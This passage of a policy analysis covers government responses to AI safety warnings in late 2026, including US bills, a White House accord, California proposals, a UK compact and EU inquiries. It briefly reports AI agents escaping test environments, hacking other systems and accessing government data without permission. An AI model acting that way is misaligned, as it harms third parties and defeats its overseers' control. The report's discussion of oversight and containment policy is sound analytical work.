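Kennedy told Semafor that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible", and probably would still be in the session after the elections. He planned to ask for unanimous consent for his own kill-switch bill, but a single senator can block that procedure (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and both senators said there would be no committee action before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

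But the calendar was only part of the explanation. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue a month before a presidential election, but the administration had asked for that law and the crisis was obvious. In 2026 the president opposed regulation, and many lawmakers doubted the main danger. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to do well in the elections and could then write a bill on their own terms. Several told Solender that AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

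### A new name and a voluntary accord

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 15 September, Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. On 29 September, Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and six companies signed a safety accord. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives.

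Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" changed little in law. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The White House argued that the old name suggested the tools merely copied human thinking. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in.

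The new name could also confuse the debate. When Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence, he presumably means AI far beyond human ability, but in an official letter "super intelligence" now includes an ordinary chatbot.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the accord. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The accord is voluntary and contains no deadlines. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord did not make clear what would happen to a company that broke it.

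Those came from a new task force. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

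- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Each company therefore had four weeks to hire an auditor, which is much faster than any of the laws examined earlier. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one question. An auditor who started on 31 December and took as long would finish in mid-March, six months after Coxon's post.

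The dates are still useful because outsiders can check whether the companies have met them. Outsiders will find it harder to judge an audit's quality, and the accord sets no fine for a company that ignores a bad result, though the company would risk its reputation.

### How do the three bills compare?

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June its sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan later revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte, who had co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one.

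The other two bills came after the elections. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released the bill as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time.

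*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Developers need approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |
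| Testing | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Independent organisations test the models | Independent organisations test the models |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Democratic | Democratic |

FRONTIER and SAFE can be judged against a coalition letter to the Senate dated 16 September (ARI, 2026). The letter asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. FRONTIER does not meet the first request. SAFE has government standards and leaves state laws alone, and its evaluators would be independent of the companies, though not of the government.

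MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies may be treating voluntary access as close to permission, even though the June order disclaimed any licence. An informal system is quicker to set up, but it leaves companies with no clear rule to appeal to if officials treat them unfairly.

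SAFE is also the first bill that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how fast the company increases the inputs used to develop them. A limit on capabilities would cover gains from better algorithms, which a cap on computing power alone would not. But a capability limit requires a reliable way to measure capability, which nobody has for the most dangerous abilities.

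CAISI could also require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face.

The biggest weakness of SAFE is its timetable, the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues give. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the halting power would arrive about six months after the draft, and most of the other measures would arrive in December 2028, two years after the draft. At the middle rate in the earlier table, which implies an average wait of three years and four months, the danger would have a 14% chance of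 arriving before the halting power and a 45% chance of arriving before those later measures.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because officials must write the standards and hire evaluators who can work inside the companies. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start before the evaluations do, so for most of the first 18 months the Secretary would lack the evaluators who are supposed to identify such a model.

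None of the bills is close to becoming law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

Companies have also tried to shape the legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Supporters of fast action tend to overlook that a company with a bill ready has an advantage when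 lawmakers want one quickly, and that a weak law could make it harder to pass a better one later.

### What happened outside Washington?

On 7 December, the first day of their new session, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure there are plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

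If the package moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect around the end of 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably have taken over AI research. A moratorium restricts companies far more than SB 53 did, so it would probably face stronger opposition. It might also conflict with federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced, would override state laws on model development for three years.

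On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

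The compact is still only a proposal, and it may delay national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could end 2027 without either international principles or a bill of its own.

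The European Commission can already use the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

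However, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply to AI at the stage when these escapes happened.

### What did the warnings cause?

The warnings came between the July hacking incident and the November elections, and several bills already existed, so what governments did afterward can't all be credited to the warnings. They probably influenced some types of response more than others.

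| Type of response | What had happened by 7 December | Likely role of the September warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Dozens of members of Congress called for action | Large |
| Proposals | Congress had three bills, California had a package and Britain proposed a compact | Some, together with the incidents and the elections |
| Voluntary commitments | Six companies signed the accord and later accepted deadlines | Probably affected the timing |
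| Binding law | Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and the Commission planned to use an existing one | Little or none |

The case that the warnings had an effect is strongest for congressional attention. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, but Solender traces the frenzy in Congress to Coxon's post in September. Even then, lawmakers rarely cited the warnings alone. Senator Schiff, who later sponsored MONITOR, mentioned both the week's warnings and "rogue collusive AI agents" in a 13 September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Schiff also wrote of having heard about the existential threat for years and had already put forward several bipartisan proposals, so the warnings were more likely an occasion to act than a reason to change position.

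The coalition letter likewise cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In September, the news site that published Robles' article also reported new incidents in which OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

The accord looks like a response to both the warnings and the incidents. Johnson announced the White House meeting a week after Coxon's post, while answering questions about human extinction, which suggests that the warnings affected its timing. But the later commitments are more about incidents than extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the kind of access that Hugging Face experienced.

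Some of the legislation grew out of work that began before the warnings. Trahan and Obernolte's draft dates from June, and Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill already existed when Coxon resigned. So did a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Cantwell published her six principles for AI governance in early October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), but she had already been asking for independent testing and strong federal standards.

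The biggest change between September and December was in how far the bills went. In September, Trahan and Obernolte's measure would still have overridden state laws for three years, but by December none of the three leading bills would have. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The warnings, the incidents and the elections could each have contributed, but nobody can measure how much each one did.

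The elections mattered more for changing who runs Congress than as a verdict on AI. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). But from January, Democrats, who had made most of the calls for action, will choose which bills get a hearing. Work on SAFE probably began before the elections, since its sponsors published their outline only 16 days after the vote and a bill that broad takes longer to prepare. The results may well have encouraged the sponsors to be more ambitious.

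The warnings probably had little to do with the Commission's investigations, which concern specific incidents that the companies disclosed. Their influence on California is harder to judge. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer whom Newsweek asked about the state's bills, pointed to falling public trust and to incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, and said there was "more consensus than ever that the frontier needs to be paced". Coxon and colleagues may have helped to create that consensus, but one lawyer's comment is not enough to tell how much.

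The next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, will provide better evidence. If Republicans who called for action in September sponsor strict bills in 2027, the warnings or the incidents probably changed some minds. If nearly all the support for such bills comes from Democrats, the change in party control is the simpler explanation.
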